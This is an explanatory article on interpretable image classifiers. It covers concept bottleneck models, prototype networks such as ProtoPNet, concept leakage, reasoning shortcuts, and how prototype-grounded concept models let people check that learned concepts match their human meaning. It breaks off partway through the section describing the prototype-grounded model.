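# Checking that learned concepts match human meaning with visual prototypes and human correction

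## What are concept models and prototype networks?

Concept models and prototype networks are two types of image classifier whose intermediate steps a person can read. An ordinary deep network turns a photograph's pixels into an answer through a long chain of unnamed numbers. A concept model first predicts a list of named features, such as "hooked beak" or "black wing", and then uses that list to work out the answer. A prototype network compares parts of the photograph with stored examples and bases its answer on how closely they match. Researchers designed both so that users could see the reasons for an answer and, in some versions, correct them.

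Concept alignment is the agreement between what a learned concept responds to and what people mean by its name. Suppose a bird classifier outputs "hooked beak" with a probability of 0.97 for a photograph, then names a species of albatross. The user can't tell from this output whether the network responded to a hooked beak. If most of the hook-beaked birds in the training photographs were out at sea, a network that responds to open water would give nearly the same outputs as one that responds to the bend at the tip of the beak. Human labels would separate the two networks only if someone tested them on hook-beaked birds on land or straight-beaked birds at sea. A picture of the image region behind the output would help, but if the region covers the whole head, the user still can't tell whether the beak, the eye or the feather colour raised the score.

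### The concept bottleneck model

Systems from 2009 recognised faces and animals using lists of attributes, but networks that predict the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks and gave it the form that most later work uses.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) consists of two functions. The concept predictor g takes an image x and returns k numbers, one for each concept. The task predictor f takes those k numbers and returns the label, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). The k numbers are a "bottleneck" because they are the only information about the image that f receives. Training requires images that carry both a label and a human-supplied value for every concept, but the trained model needs only an image. To turn an existing network into a CBM, Koh and colleagues resize one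 of its layers to k units and add a penalty that trains each unit to match its own concept.

The concept loss is a penalty that measures how far the predicted concept values are from the human labels. The task loss measures how far the predicted answer is from the true one. There are three usual ways to combine these losses.

In independent training, developers fit g to the concept labels and, separately, fit f to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two halves meet only at test time, when f receives g's estimates in place of the true values. In sequential training, developers fit g first and then fit f on g's estimates, which lets f adapt to g's systematic errors. In joint training, they fit both halves at once by minimising

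task loss + λ × concept loss,

where the number λ sets the price of a concept error. As λ falls towards zero, the concept labels lose their influence and the model becomes an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. At values in between, the concepts can drift away from the human labels wherever drifting improves the answer.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on two tasks. The first was grading the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays on a four-step scale, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was naming the species of a bird in the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. On the x-rays, the joint and sequential CBMs had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, slightly lower than a standard network's 0.441. The standard network did better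 on the birds, misclassifying 17.5% of the test photographs, compared with 19.9% for the joint CBM and about 24% for the other two.

The bird models got only about 3% of the concept values wrong, but a typical concept has about nine negative labels for each positive one, so a model that always predicted "no" would also be right most of the time. The F1 score, which doesn't count correct negatives, was still high at 0.92. This is well above the 0.77 that the same team got when they tried to read the concepts out of a standard network after training.

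Designers also choose whether g passes soft or hard concepts to f. A soft concept is a graded value, either a probability or the raw score (logit) that is converted into one. A hard concept is the value rounded to yes or no. In the bird experiments, the sequential and joint models passed logits, while the joint model in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) passed probabilities. Graded values can carry information beyond the concept they are named for. A score of 0.71 rather than 0.64 for "red belly" might encode something about the bird's size or surroundings, and a task predictor trained on such scores can learn to use it. This is called concept leakage, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites three studies that found CBMs prone to it. Rounding removes the gradations that carry this extra information, but it also discards real uncertainty about the concept.

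### Correcting a concept at test time

The bottleneck lets a person correct the model's concept values. If a radiologist sees that what the model scored as a bone spur is only an artefact of the x-ray, she can overwrite that value, and f then recomputes the grade from the corrected list. This correction, called a concept intervention, changes a number inside the model and does not imply that the concept causes the disease. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling does not cause arthritis. Correcting a wrong value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade, because swelling and arthritis are correlated.

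Their experiment, the first systematic test of interventions on CBMs, simulated the radiologist with a program that had access to the true labels (an oracle). The program replaced the predicted concept values in the test set with the true ones, one at a time, and the researchers measured the task error after each replacement. For the x-rays, they fixed the order in advance, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

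Without corrections, the independently trained model was slightly worse than the sequential and joint models, but it was the best of the three once the oracle had replaced all ten concept values. This is because f in the independent model was trained on true concept values, which are exactly what a full set of corrections provides. In the sequential and joint models, f was trained on g's estimates, so the true values have a different distribution from its training inputs.

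When λ was set to 0.01 on the x-rays, which gives the answer far more weight than the concepts, feeding the true concept values into the joint model made its predictions slightly worse. This failure bears directly on alignment because the units still had the names of clinical concepts, but their learned values had drifted so far from those concepts that the true values no longer worked as inputs. No one has yet explained why replacing the small three-layer network used for f with a single linear layer made interventions less effective, even though accuracy before any intervention was about the same.

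The procedure needed some changes for the birds. Many bird concepts are values of the same property (wing red, wing black, and so on), so the oracle corrected each such group at once, as a person who names the wing colour would. Because f took logits, which have no true value to copy in, the researchers set each logit to the 5th or the 95th percentile of its range in the training data. They drew the groups in random order, and accuracy rose little over the first few corrections. Corrections worked better when f took probabilities instead, but the error without any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

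No people took part in these tests. The simulated expert never makes a mistake, and the "true" values for the birds were species-wide labels, which ignore differences in sex and age. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic for these reasons. They take the x-ray results as a hint that a radiologist working with a CBM might outperform either alone, but say that showing this would take more careful human studies.

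Later work refined the choice of which concept to correct and dropped the assumption that concepts are independent. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the stochastic CBM of 2024 as capturing correlations between concepts with a multivariate normal distribution, so a correction to "black wing" can also shift the estimate for "black back". In all these versions, though, the correction applies to one image and leaves the model's faults in place for the next. How a model might learn from interventions was one of the questions Koh and colleagues left open.

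### ProtoPNet, step by step

Prototype networks start from examples instead of words. A birder asked why a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow may point to its head and wing bars and say they look like those of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a classifier that works by such comparisons, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet). It was the first part-prototype network, and it learns from species labels alone, so nobody has to mark the head or wing in any photograph or supply concept labels.

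The network takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Its convolutional layers, which are standard in image recognition, reduce the photograph to a feature map, a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of D numbers that describes one patch of the photograph, where D is 128, 256 or 512. A prototype is a list of the same length. The network has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB.

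The network then compares every cell with every prototype. It takes the difference between the two lists, number by number, and adds up the squares to get a squared distance d². A small distance means a good match, so a formula turns the distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

Here log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small constant that, in the words of *This Looks Like Those* (2023), serves "to avoid numerical overflow". Without it, a perfect match would mean dividing by zero. With ε = 0.0001 the formula gives these values:

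| Squared distance d² | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The curve is very steep near zero. The score falls to half its maximum by the time the squared distance reaches 0.01, and little of it remains beyond 1. A near-copy of a prototype therefore scores much higher than a loose resemblance. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) mentions a similarly shaped exponential curve, exp(−γd²), as an alternative.

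Each prototype now has 49 similarity scores, one per cell. The network uses only the largest as the prototype's overall score, which measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the photograph. The full grid of scores can be enlarged to the size of the photograph to make a heat map of where the match was best.

Finally, the network computes a total for each species by multiplying each prototype's similarity score by that species' weight for the prototype and adding the results. For a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report a score of 6.499 for the match between the bird's head and a prototype head of that species, and 4.392 for the wing. With ε at 0.0001, those scores would correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. The red-bellied woodpecker had the highest total, so the network classified the photograph correctly. The explanation consists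 of what produced the answer: for each prototype, its contribution to the total, its heat map, and the training photograph it came from.

### How the prototypes come about

Training has three stages, which developers can repeat in a cycle. In the first, they adjust the convolutional layers and the prototypes together while holding the final weights fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. Two losses are added to the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. For each training photograph, the clustering loss takes the smallest squared distance between any of its patches and any prototype of the right species, and training lowers the average of these distances. The separation loss uses prototypes of the wrong species instead, and training raises that distance. Together, the losses are meant to ensure that every photograph of a cardinal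 has at least one patch close to a cardinal prototype and no patch close to a prototype of another species.

These losses don't require prototypes to show parts of the bird, such as beaks or wings, so a patch of sea can become a prototype if it appears in photographs of one species and not in others. Chen and colleagues found background prototypes and could remove many automatically, because the training patches nearest to such a prototype usually came from a mixture of species. This test would miss background that appears with only one species, which is more dangerous because it predicts the label in the training photographs but may not do so elsewhere. A feature that correlates with a label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means is called a confounder. Bontempelli and colleagues observe that confounders such as patches of sky or foliage end up as prototypes in ProtoPNets.

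The second stage is projection. Before this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not have come from any photograph. Projection replaces it with the closest list produced by a patch of a training photograph of the same species, so the prototype can be shown as a picture. To display it, the software runs the source photograph through the network, enlarges the heat map, and cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the pixels in the top 5% of activation.

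Moving a prototype could change the network's answers, but Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits how much the species totals can change. If projection moves the prototypes only a short way relative to their distance from the photograph's own patches, and some further conditions hold, the total for the correct species falls by at most m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and the total for any wrong species rises by at most the same amount. Here m is the number of prototypes per species and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the prototypes may move. A correctly classified photograph therefore keeps its classification if the correct species led the runner-up by more than twice that amount. With ten prototypes per species, the bound is between 6.9 and 8.1, so the guarantee needs a lead of roughly 14 to 16 points and does not cover closer predictions. For comparison, a perfect match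 with a single prototype scores 9.21 at ε = 0.0001.

In the third stage, developers refit only the final weights, with a penalty that drives the negative ones towards zero. This is meant to make the network rely more on evidence for a species ("this head looks like that woodpecker's head") and less on elimination.

Using prototypes lowers accuracy only slightly, if at all. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets on six standard networks and compared each with the same network without prototypes, using bird photographs cropped to the bird. ProtoPNet was more accurate on two of the six and less accurate on four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. Its accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%. Adding together the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but it also tripled the number of prototypes a reader has to examine.

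The absolute figures on CUB require some caution. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, a large collection that developers commonly use to pretrain image networks. A pretrained network may therefore have already trained on some of the test photographs. Both ProtoPNet and the bird CBMs started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. The overlap affects comparisons between models with the same starting point less than it affects the percentages.

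Later networks have kept the basic design but changed its parts. Several measure similarity by the angle between two vectors (lists of numbers) and ignore the vectors' lengths. Moffett, Willard and colleagues report in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that using such a measure in the original ProtoPNet makes training much less sensitive to its settings. They also say that networks of this family are hard to understand because they have so many prototypes.

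### Names without evidence, evidence without names

For each concept, such as "hooked beak", a concept bottleneck model (CBM) gives the user a word and a probability that the concept is present. An ordinary neural network computes this probability from the pixels, and the output doesn't show what in the image it was based on. Heat maps made afterward can highlight a region of one photograph, but Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) object in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* that these maps explain single predictions, not what the concept means to the model in general. A user who relies on the word therefore has to assume that it is accurate.

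ProtoPNet has the opposite gap. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype models, gives three reasons why researchers consider it interpretable: the final step is a simple weighted sum, that sum depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the model learns in training. Projection ensures that each prototype is a patch of a real photograph, but nothing labels the feature that the model matches. If the patch shows a woodpecker's red crown, the match may rest on the colour, the shape of the head, the texture of the feathers or the contrast with the sky, and viewers will name whichever comes to mind. This problem was clear early on, and *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) added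 a separate method just to explain the prototypes that ProtoPNet has learned.

Because a ProtoPNet's prototypes have no names, users also can't correct it as they can a CBM. In a CBM, the radiologist can change "bone spur" from yes to no, but a ProtoPNet gives only a similarity to patch number 1,204. The prototype-grounded concept model (PGCM) of Colamonaco and colleagues addresses this by combining the two designs and attaching concept names to prototypes.

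### Three questions to keep apart

Writers on interpretability often conflate whether a concept's label is correct, whether the concept responds to the right thing, and whether a person can check that it does. A concept can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

Researchers check whether a model labels concepts correctly by comparing its predictions with human labels on images held back from training. The share of predictions that match is the concept accuracy, which Koh and colleagues use to estimate alignment. A model with perfect concept accuracy on all possible inputs would be aligned for all practical purposes, but no test set contains every input. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still score well on a skewed test set.

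Checking whether the concept responds to the right thing requires a different test that separates features which normally appear together. For example, a tester could cover the beak and leave the sea visible, or paste the bird onto a meadow. Learned concepts may fail such a test. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) reports that the concepts of trained CBMs did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the images.

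Whether a person can check what a model has learned depends partly on the person. A CBM might respond only to hooked beaks, and its user would still have no way to know. A prototype network might show a clear picture of a beak that the user misinterprets. Only an experiment with human subjects can establish how well the display works, and a designer's own claim that the prototypes are easy to recognise is weak evidence.

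### The recurring datasets

Four image datasets recur in this research. They differ in how hard the concepts are to see and in how well anyone can know what a correct concept would respond to.

CUB, the bird dataset, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe how crowdworkers labelled each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of a particular body part, and marked the positions of 15 parts. The attribute labels are noisy because the workers were not birders and could disagree about, for example, whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of the species the same labels, keeping the 112 attributes that then applied to at least ten species. As a result, a photograph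 keeps its beak-shape label even when the bird has turned its head away, so training rewards the model for predicting the right shape when the beak isn't visible.

MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* contains 202,599 face images of 10,177 celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes. For part-based models, researchers use a version with outlines of regions such as hair, skin, lips and nose. Colamonaco and colleagues have the model use concepts visible in those four regions to predict three broader attributes: "young", "attractive" and "male".

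ColorMNIST+ shows two handwritten digits, each coloured red, green or blue at random. The concepts are the digits, and the task is to give their sum. The concepts are easy to see, and colour is irrelevant to the task. The older ColorMNIST is a different dataset, in which each digit has its own colour during training and the colours change at test time. A simple network reached 100% accuracy on the older dataset's training images but 23% on its test images, because it had learned the colours.

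CLEVR-Hans3 is a dataset of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and its concepts are shape, colour, size and material. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, deliberately gave two of its three classes misleading features in the training and validation images. Class one is defined by a large cube and a large cylinder, but in those images the large cube is always grey. Class two is defined by a small sphere and a small metal cube, but the sphere is always metal too. Class three, defined by a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, has no misleading feature. In the test images, the large cube takes random colours and the small sphere may be rubber. Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. Because Stammer and colleagues wrote the rules, they know which features a model should use, and the gap between validation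 and test accuracy shows how much it relies on others. A standard network scored 99.6% on the validation images and 70.3% on the test images, and most of its errors came from the grey cube.

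## How can a concept have the right label and the wrong meaning?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can predict "black tail" correctly on almost every test photograph without using any pixels from the tail. Concept accuracy only compares predictions with human labels, so a model can score well by using any feature that accompanies the label in the test photographs.

### Two concepts that nearly always occur together

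Suppose a test set contains 10,000 bird photographs with correct labels for "black tail" and "black back", and the two nearly always occur together:

| | Black back | No black back |
|---|---|---|
| Black tail | 980 | 20 |
| No black tail | 30 | 8,970 |

Suppose a network detects black backs perfectly but ignores tails, and we use its output as the prediction for "black tail". It is right on 980 + 8,970 photographs, so its concept accuracy is 99.5%, and its F1 score is 97.5%. But it is wrong on all 50 photographs where the tail and the back differ.

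A developer who chose between models by accuracy would prefer this detector to one that does respond to tails but misreads 3% of the photographs and so scores only 97%. A smaller test set might not expose the problem, since a random sample of 200 photographs has about a 37% chance of containing none of the 50 that reveal it. If the model is used somewhere else, where the tail and the back differ in half of the birds, its accuracy on "black tail" drops to 50%.

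Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, prove a more general result. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and s particular values of those concepts are clues to another concept. Each clue is present in at least a share β of the images, and whenever it is present, it gives the right value of the other concept with a probability of at least 1 − α. Then some predictor that uses only the known concepts has an error rate on the other concept of at most

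α + (1 − β)^s.

The second term allows for images that contain none of the clues. With ten clues, each 98% reliable and present in 30% of images, the bound is 0.02 + 0.028, or just under 5%. A predictor of this kind could name the colour of a tail from the rest of the bird. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, so experiments must test whether training produces one.

### Concepts predicted from the wrong part of the image

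Early evidence came from saliency maps, which show how strongly a network's output depends on each pixel. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) applied three saliency methods to bird CBMs, using photographs on which the models had predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird, whether the developers had trained the two halves of the model jointly or independently. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the leg.

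Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, went beyond individual examples like these and measured how often a concept's saliency map peaks near the annotated body part. For every photograph that has a given concept, they centred a box of 90 by 90 pixels on the peak of the map and counted a hit if the body part lay inside it. They averaged the hits over photographs and concepts. Standard CBMs built on eight networks scored between 11.7% and 26.2%. If the cropped photographs measured 224 pixels a side, as they do in ProtoPNet, the box would cover 16% of the picture, so a box placed at random would do about as well as the weaker models.

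Covering part of the picture is a more direct test, because it doesn't depend on a saliency method. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a CBM's predicted probability for "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7% after they removed the bird's head from the image. Raman and colleagues systematically blacked out the region that belongs to a concept and measured how much the concept's predicted probability changed, then repeated the measurement with an unrelated concept's region blacked out instead. If the prediction rests on the right region, the first change should be large and the second close to zero.

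| Images | Model | Change when the concept's own region is covered | Change when an unrelated region is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | Standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Artificial shapes | Standard CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |

For the birds, it made almost no difference which region the researchers covered. The network could still predict tail colour when the tail was covered, and Raman and colleagues conclude that it inferred the colour from the body or head. The network mostly used the right region in the artificial images, where each position holds a triangle or a square and the shape in one position gives no information about the others.

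Raman and colleagues also searched the artificial images for the pixel changes outside a concept's region that would alter its prediction most. For the seven-layer network in the table, these changes could swing a prediction from one extreme to the other, even though the network's concept accuracy was perfect. The researchers count this as a failure to respect the concept's region. But ordinary pictures don't contain such patterns, and the masking result for the same network suggests that it normally relies on the right shape. The search is therefore better evidence of how easily someone could fool the network than of what its concept predictions usually depend on.

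The bird labels may explain much of the difference between datasets. Every photograph of a species has the same labels, so a network could reach perfect concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its attributes in a table. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that earlier failures came from a dataset of this kind, and argues for labelling each image separately and marking a concept as present only where it is visible.

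The results for everyday scenes support this argument only in part. The concepts there are objects such as bowls and spoons, labelled image by image. The gap between the effects of covering the right object and covering an unrelated one is wider than for the birds, but covering the unrelated object still had about two-thirds of the effect. Objects that tend to appear together create the same ambiguity as black tails and black backs. More varied training data helps. Raman and colleagues found that predictions for images with the same true concept value differed less when the training set contained more combinations of concepts.

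### Information hidden in graded values

Concept leakage can affect even a concept predicted from the right region. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that it can occur when nothing in training rewards it. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a concept predictor to output the probabilities of "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze that predictor and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities.

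Both concepts are false for every image in the set, so their true values are useless for the task and accuracy should be 50%. The second network reached 69% because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance varies with the shape of the digit. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images vary most. Position along that direction alone can tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

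Recent work describes leakage in terms of mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In the notation of Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a concept leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where Ĉ is the predicted value of the concept, C is its true label and Y is the answer. A similar inequality, with another concept in place of Y, defines leakage between concepts. In the digit experiment, the right-hand side is zero because the true labels never vary. An accuracy of 69% on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question means that the two predicted values together reveal at least 0.11 bits out of a possible 1.

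These quantities are hard to measure in a real model because the predicted values are continuous and may have many dimensions. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes an estimate that followed the expected trends in synthetic experiments, though its stability depended on the classifier used to compute it. The paper's results for trained CBMs with soft concepts are preliminary, and it leaves real-world datasets to future work, so developers can't yet rely on the estimate to certify a model.

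Joint training encourages leakage, because extra information hidden in a concept's value can improve the final prediction. Margeloiu and colleagues tested this on the knee x-rays by training CBMs with only one concept each. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The single concept unit therefore carried much more information about the grade than the clinical finding it was named after. The independently trained models did about as well as the true concept values, as expected without leakage.

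Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect in an artificial task where the best possible score is easy to calculate. The answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When those two disagree, the answer depends on the third, so a predictor given only the two true values can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept values must have carried information about the third number.

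This becomes a problem when someone tries to read or correct the concepts. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared soft and hard concepts on the bird photographs. Its strict measure of concept accuracy counted a photograph only if all 112 concepts were right. A joint model that gave the concept loss a weight of 0.01 got every concept right for 0.1% of photographs, but the species right for 82.1%. A model with hard concepts got every concept right for 68.0% and the species right for 79.5%.

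Replacing predicted concepts with true ones improved the hard model but quickly made the soft joint models worse, because it erased the extra information their task predictors relied on. Havasi and colleagues then changed the hard model to predict the concepts in sequence, each based on the earlier ones. This raised its species accuracy to 81.7%, so most of the apparent advantage of soft concepts on this dataset could be achieved without leakage.

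Hard concepts don't rule out leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding the concepts correctly brought accuracy down to about 0.5 on artificial data where the concepts had no bearing on the answer. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about handwritten digits. Each concept splits the images into two groups, and enough of these splits together distinguish images quite precisely.

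### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. Without the concept "scales", for example, a model limited to the listed concepts may be unable to recognise a reptile. The remedy is to let the missing information through while keeping the named concepts usable.

The main experiment used only 22 of the bird concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independently trained CBM, which leaks very little, with a hybrid model that adds 500 unlabelled units to the 22 named ones. The hybrid model was trained with an extra penalty for wrong answers when all the named concepts were set to their true values. This pushes the task predictor to use the named concepts where they help and the unlabelled units for the rest. The independent model identified the right species in 47.6% of the photographs,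 and the hybrid model in 73.3%. The hybrid model also responded better to corrections and predicted the 22 concepts almost as well as the independent model (an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%).

The hybrid model also seemed to use the named concepts much as the independent model did. Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the extra penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

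These results are good evidence against the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. They have less bearing on alignment, because an intervention replaces the concept predictor's output and therefore tests only the task predictor. Intervening on a unit that responds to open water instead of hooked beaks can still work perfectly, because a person supplies the right value. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained an ordinary network with the extra penalty and no concept loss, and its answers improved after corrections too.

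The paper also accepts that the hybrid model only partly explains its answers, but argues that a model without leakage, given the same short list of concepts, would explain no more and be much less accurate. That is a reasonable defence if users mainly want correct answers and the ability to adjust them, but a user who needs to know everything behind a decision still can't learn it from the 22 named concepts.

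### Wrong concepts that give right answers

A model can also reach correct answers through hard concepts that are wrong. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. For example, suppose a model has to identify two handwritten digits and add them, and its only feedback is whether the sum is right. The training set contains only two kinds of pair, 2 and 3 (sum 5) and 2 and 4 (sum 6).

A model that reads every 2 as 1, every 3 as 4 and every 4 as 5 gets the right answers for 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, even though it misreads every digit, because it computes 1 + 4 = 5 and 1 + 5 = 6. The mistake appears when it adds 3 and 4 and answers 9 instead of 7. Adding 2 + 2 to the training set would remove this shortcut, because only 2 gives 4 when added to itself, and the other two sums then determine the readings of 3 and 4.

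More pairs don't always help if the model also learns the rule that turns concepts into answers. It could read every digit d as 9 − d and learn to subtract the total from 18. For digits a and b, this gives

18 − ((9 − a) + (9 − b)) = a + b,

which is correct for every possible pair. No test of the sums could distinguish this model from one that reads the digits properly, but a few labelled digits would expose it immediately.

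A standard CBM has labels for all its concepts, so concept accuracy would catch both of these shortcuts. The danger is greater when labels are scarce or training gives them little weight. Havasi and colleagues' soft model got 82.1% of species right even though it got almost no complete concept list right, although leakage is a likely cause in that case. Concept labels still don't protect against a wrong meaning that agrees with them, as the black-back detector does on 99.5% of photographs.

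### Labels supplied by other models

Labelling every concept by hand is expensive, so some developers use other models instead. In a label-free CBM, a language model generates a list of concepts, and a vision-language model (a network trained on images together with text) scores how well each concept fits each image. Colamonaco and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could also supply the concept labels for their prototype-grounded concept model (PGCM).

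Automatic labelling saves labour but makes concept accuracy harder to interpret. Suppose an automatic labeller gets "hooked beak" right for 90% of photographs, and its mistakes are all straight-beaked seabirds marked as hook-beaked. A model that copies the labeller exactly would score 100% against the automatic labels, while a model that responds only to hooked beaks would score 90%. The worse model would therefore rank higher. Collecting more labels from the same source wouldn't correct the ranking, but having people label a sample of the photographs would.

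Tests of whether label-free models use the right image regions for their concepts give mixed results. When Raman and colleagues covered parts of the bird photographs, a label-free CBM's predictions changed by 0.053 for the right region and 0.052 for an unrelated one, so the model hardly distinguished between them. On Huang and colleagues' saliency score, label-free CBMs did slightly better than standard ones on all eight networks, but the highest score was only 32.3%. Automatic labelling therefore doesn't seem to make models rely on the wrong regions more than species-wide human labels do, but it doesn't solve the problem either. Neither test measures how often the vision-language model misidentifies a concept.

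Espinosa Zarlenga notes two further limits. People must be able to express the concepts in words, and the labelling model must have knowledge of the subject, which it may lack in specialised fields. Ordinary users are also least likely to notice a bad label in those fields.

### Can saliency maps settle the question?

Saliency maps from many photographs can support a general conclusion, even though each map explains only a single prediction, as Colamonaco and colleagues object. The best reply to their objection is the score of Huang and colleagues, which combines the maps for every test photograph that has a given concept and so describes how the model behaves across the dataset. If the maps for "leg colour" miss the leg in most of several hundred photographs, a user has learned something general about that concept.

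Even after averaging, saliency maps may not show what the network used. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods were poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, though their own evidence depended on these methods. Huang and colleagues found that scores varied with the saliency method and chose the one that performed best. A low score could therefore reflect either a poor map or a poor concept, so tests that cover part of the image provide stronger evidence.

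A map also shows where the evidence is without showing what it is. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps. For one sparrow, the maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill looked much alike. Someone who saw only the striped-breast map might have thought the concept was sound.

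Finally, an average over test photographs gives rare cases little weight. In the black-tail example, a map that wrongly highlighted the back would reveal the mistake on any photograph. But if the network used both the tail and the back, the maps would look reasonable on almost every photograph, and we could tell which of the two decided the prediction only from the 50 unusual birds.

### Which failures a picture could reveal

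A stored picture of the evidence for a concept would make some of these failures easy to see. If a model keeps a cut-out of a bird's back as its example of "black tail", anyone can see that it shows the wrong part. A handwritten 2 stored as an example of "digit is 1" would reveal a reasoning shortcut just as quickly. Errors from automatic labelling would also be visible if the viewer knows the subject well enough.

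This works only if the picture isolates the evidence. A photograph of a whole bird with a black back and a black tail doesn't show which part matters, and a close-up of a red crown doesn't separate colour from shape. Several pictures with the same colour and different shapes would narrow the possibilities, but only if the viewer and the network compare pictures in the same way. Rare combinations of features may also be missing from the stored pictures.

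A picture can't show leakage, because a red belly looks the same whatever probability the model gives it. Detecting leakage takes a numerical test, such as checking whether the predicted concept values give more accurate answers than the true labels should allow. The PGCM tries to prevent leakage by passing only hard concept values, not probabilities, to the task predictor.

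## How does a prototype-grounded concept model show what a concept means?

A prototype-grounded concept model (PGCM) stores a set of pictures, each with a list of the concepts it stands for. To predict the concepts in a new photograph, the model cuts the photograph into parts, compares each part with the stored pictures, and assigns that part the concepts of the pictures it most resembles. Anyone can inspect the stored pictures and their concepts before the model classifies any photographs. Colamonaco and colleagues, who presented the PGCM at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, argue that users can therefore check whether the model's concepts match human meaning, while users of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) have to assume that they do.

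### From photograph to answer

A segmentation network first extracts a fixed number of parts from the image by marking the pixels that belong to each one. In a CelebA photograph the parts are the skin, hair, lips and nose, and in ColorMNIST+ they are the two digits. Each part becomes its own image, with everything else blacked out. The encoder that processes a part never receives the pixels outside it, so the model can't predict "brown hair" from the colour of someone's eyebrows.

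The encoder, a convolutional network written f_enc, turns part number i into a list of numbers, z_i = f_enc(x_i). Every prototype has a list of the same length, e_j. To compare the two, the prototype selector computes their dot product, which means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the products. It then converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

q(j | x_i) = exp(sim(z_i, e_j)) / [exp(sim(z_i, e_1)) + … + exp(sim(z_i, e_m))],

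where m is the number of prototypes. The results are all positive and add up to 1. Because of the exponential, a moderate lead in similarity is enough to take most of the probability: a prototype that leads another by 4 gets about 55 times as much.

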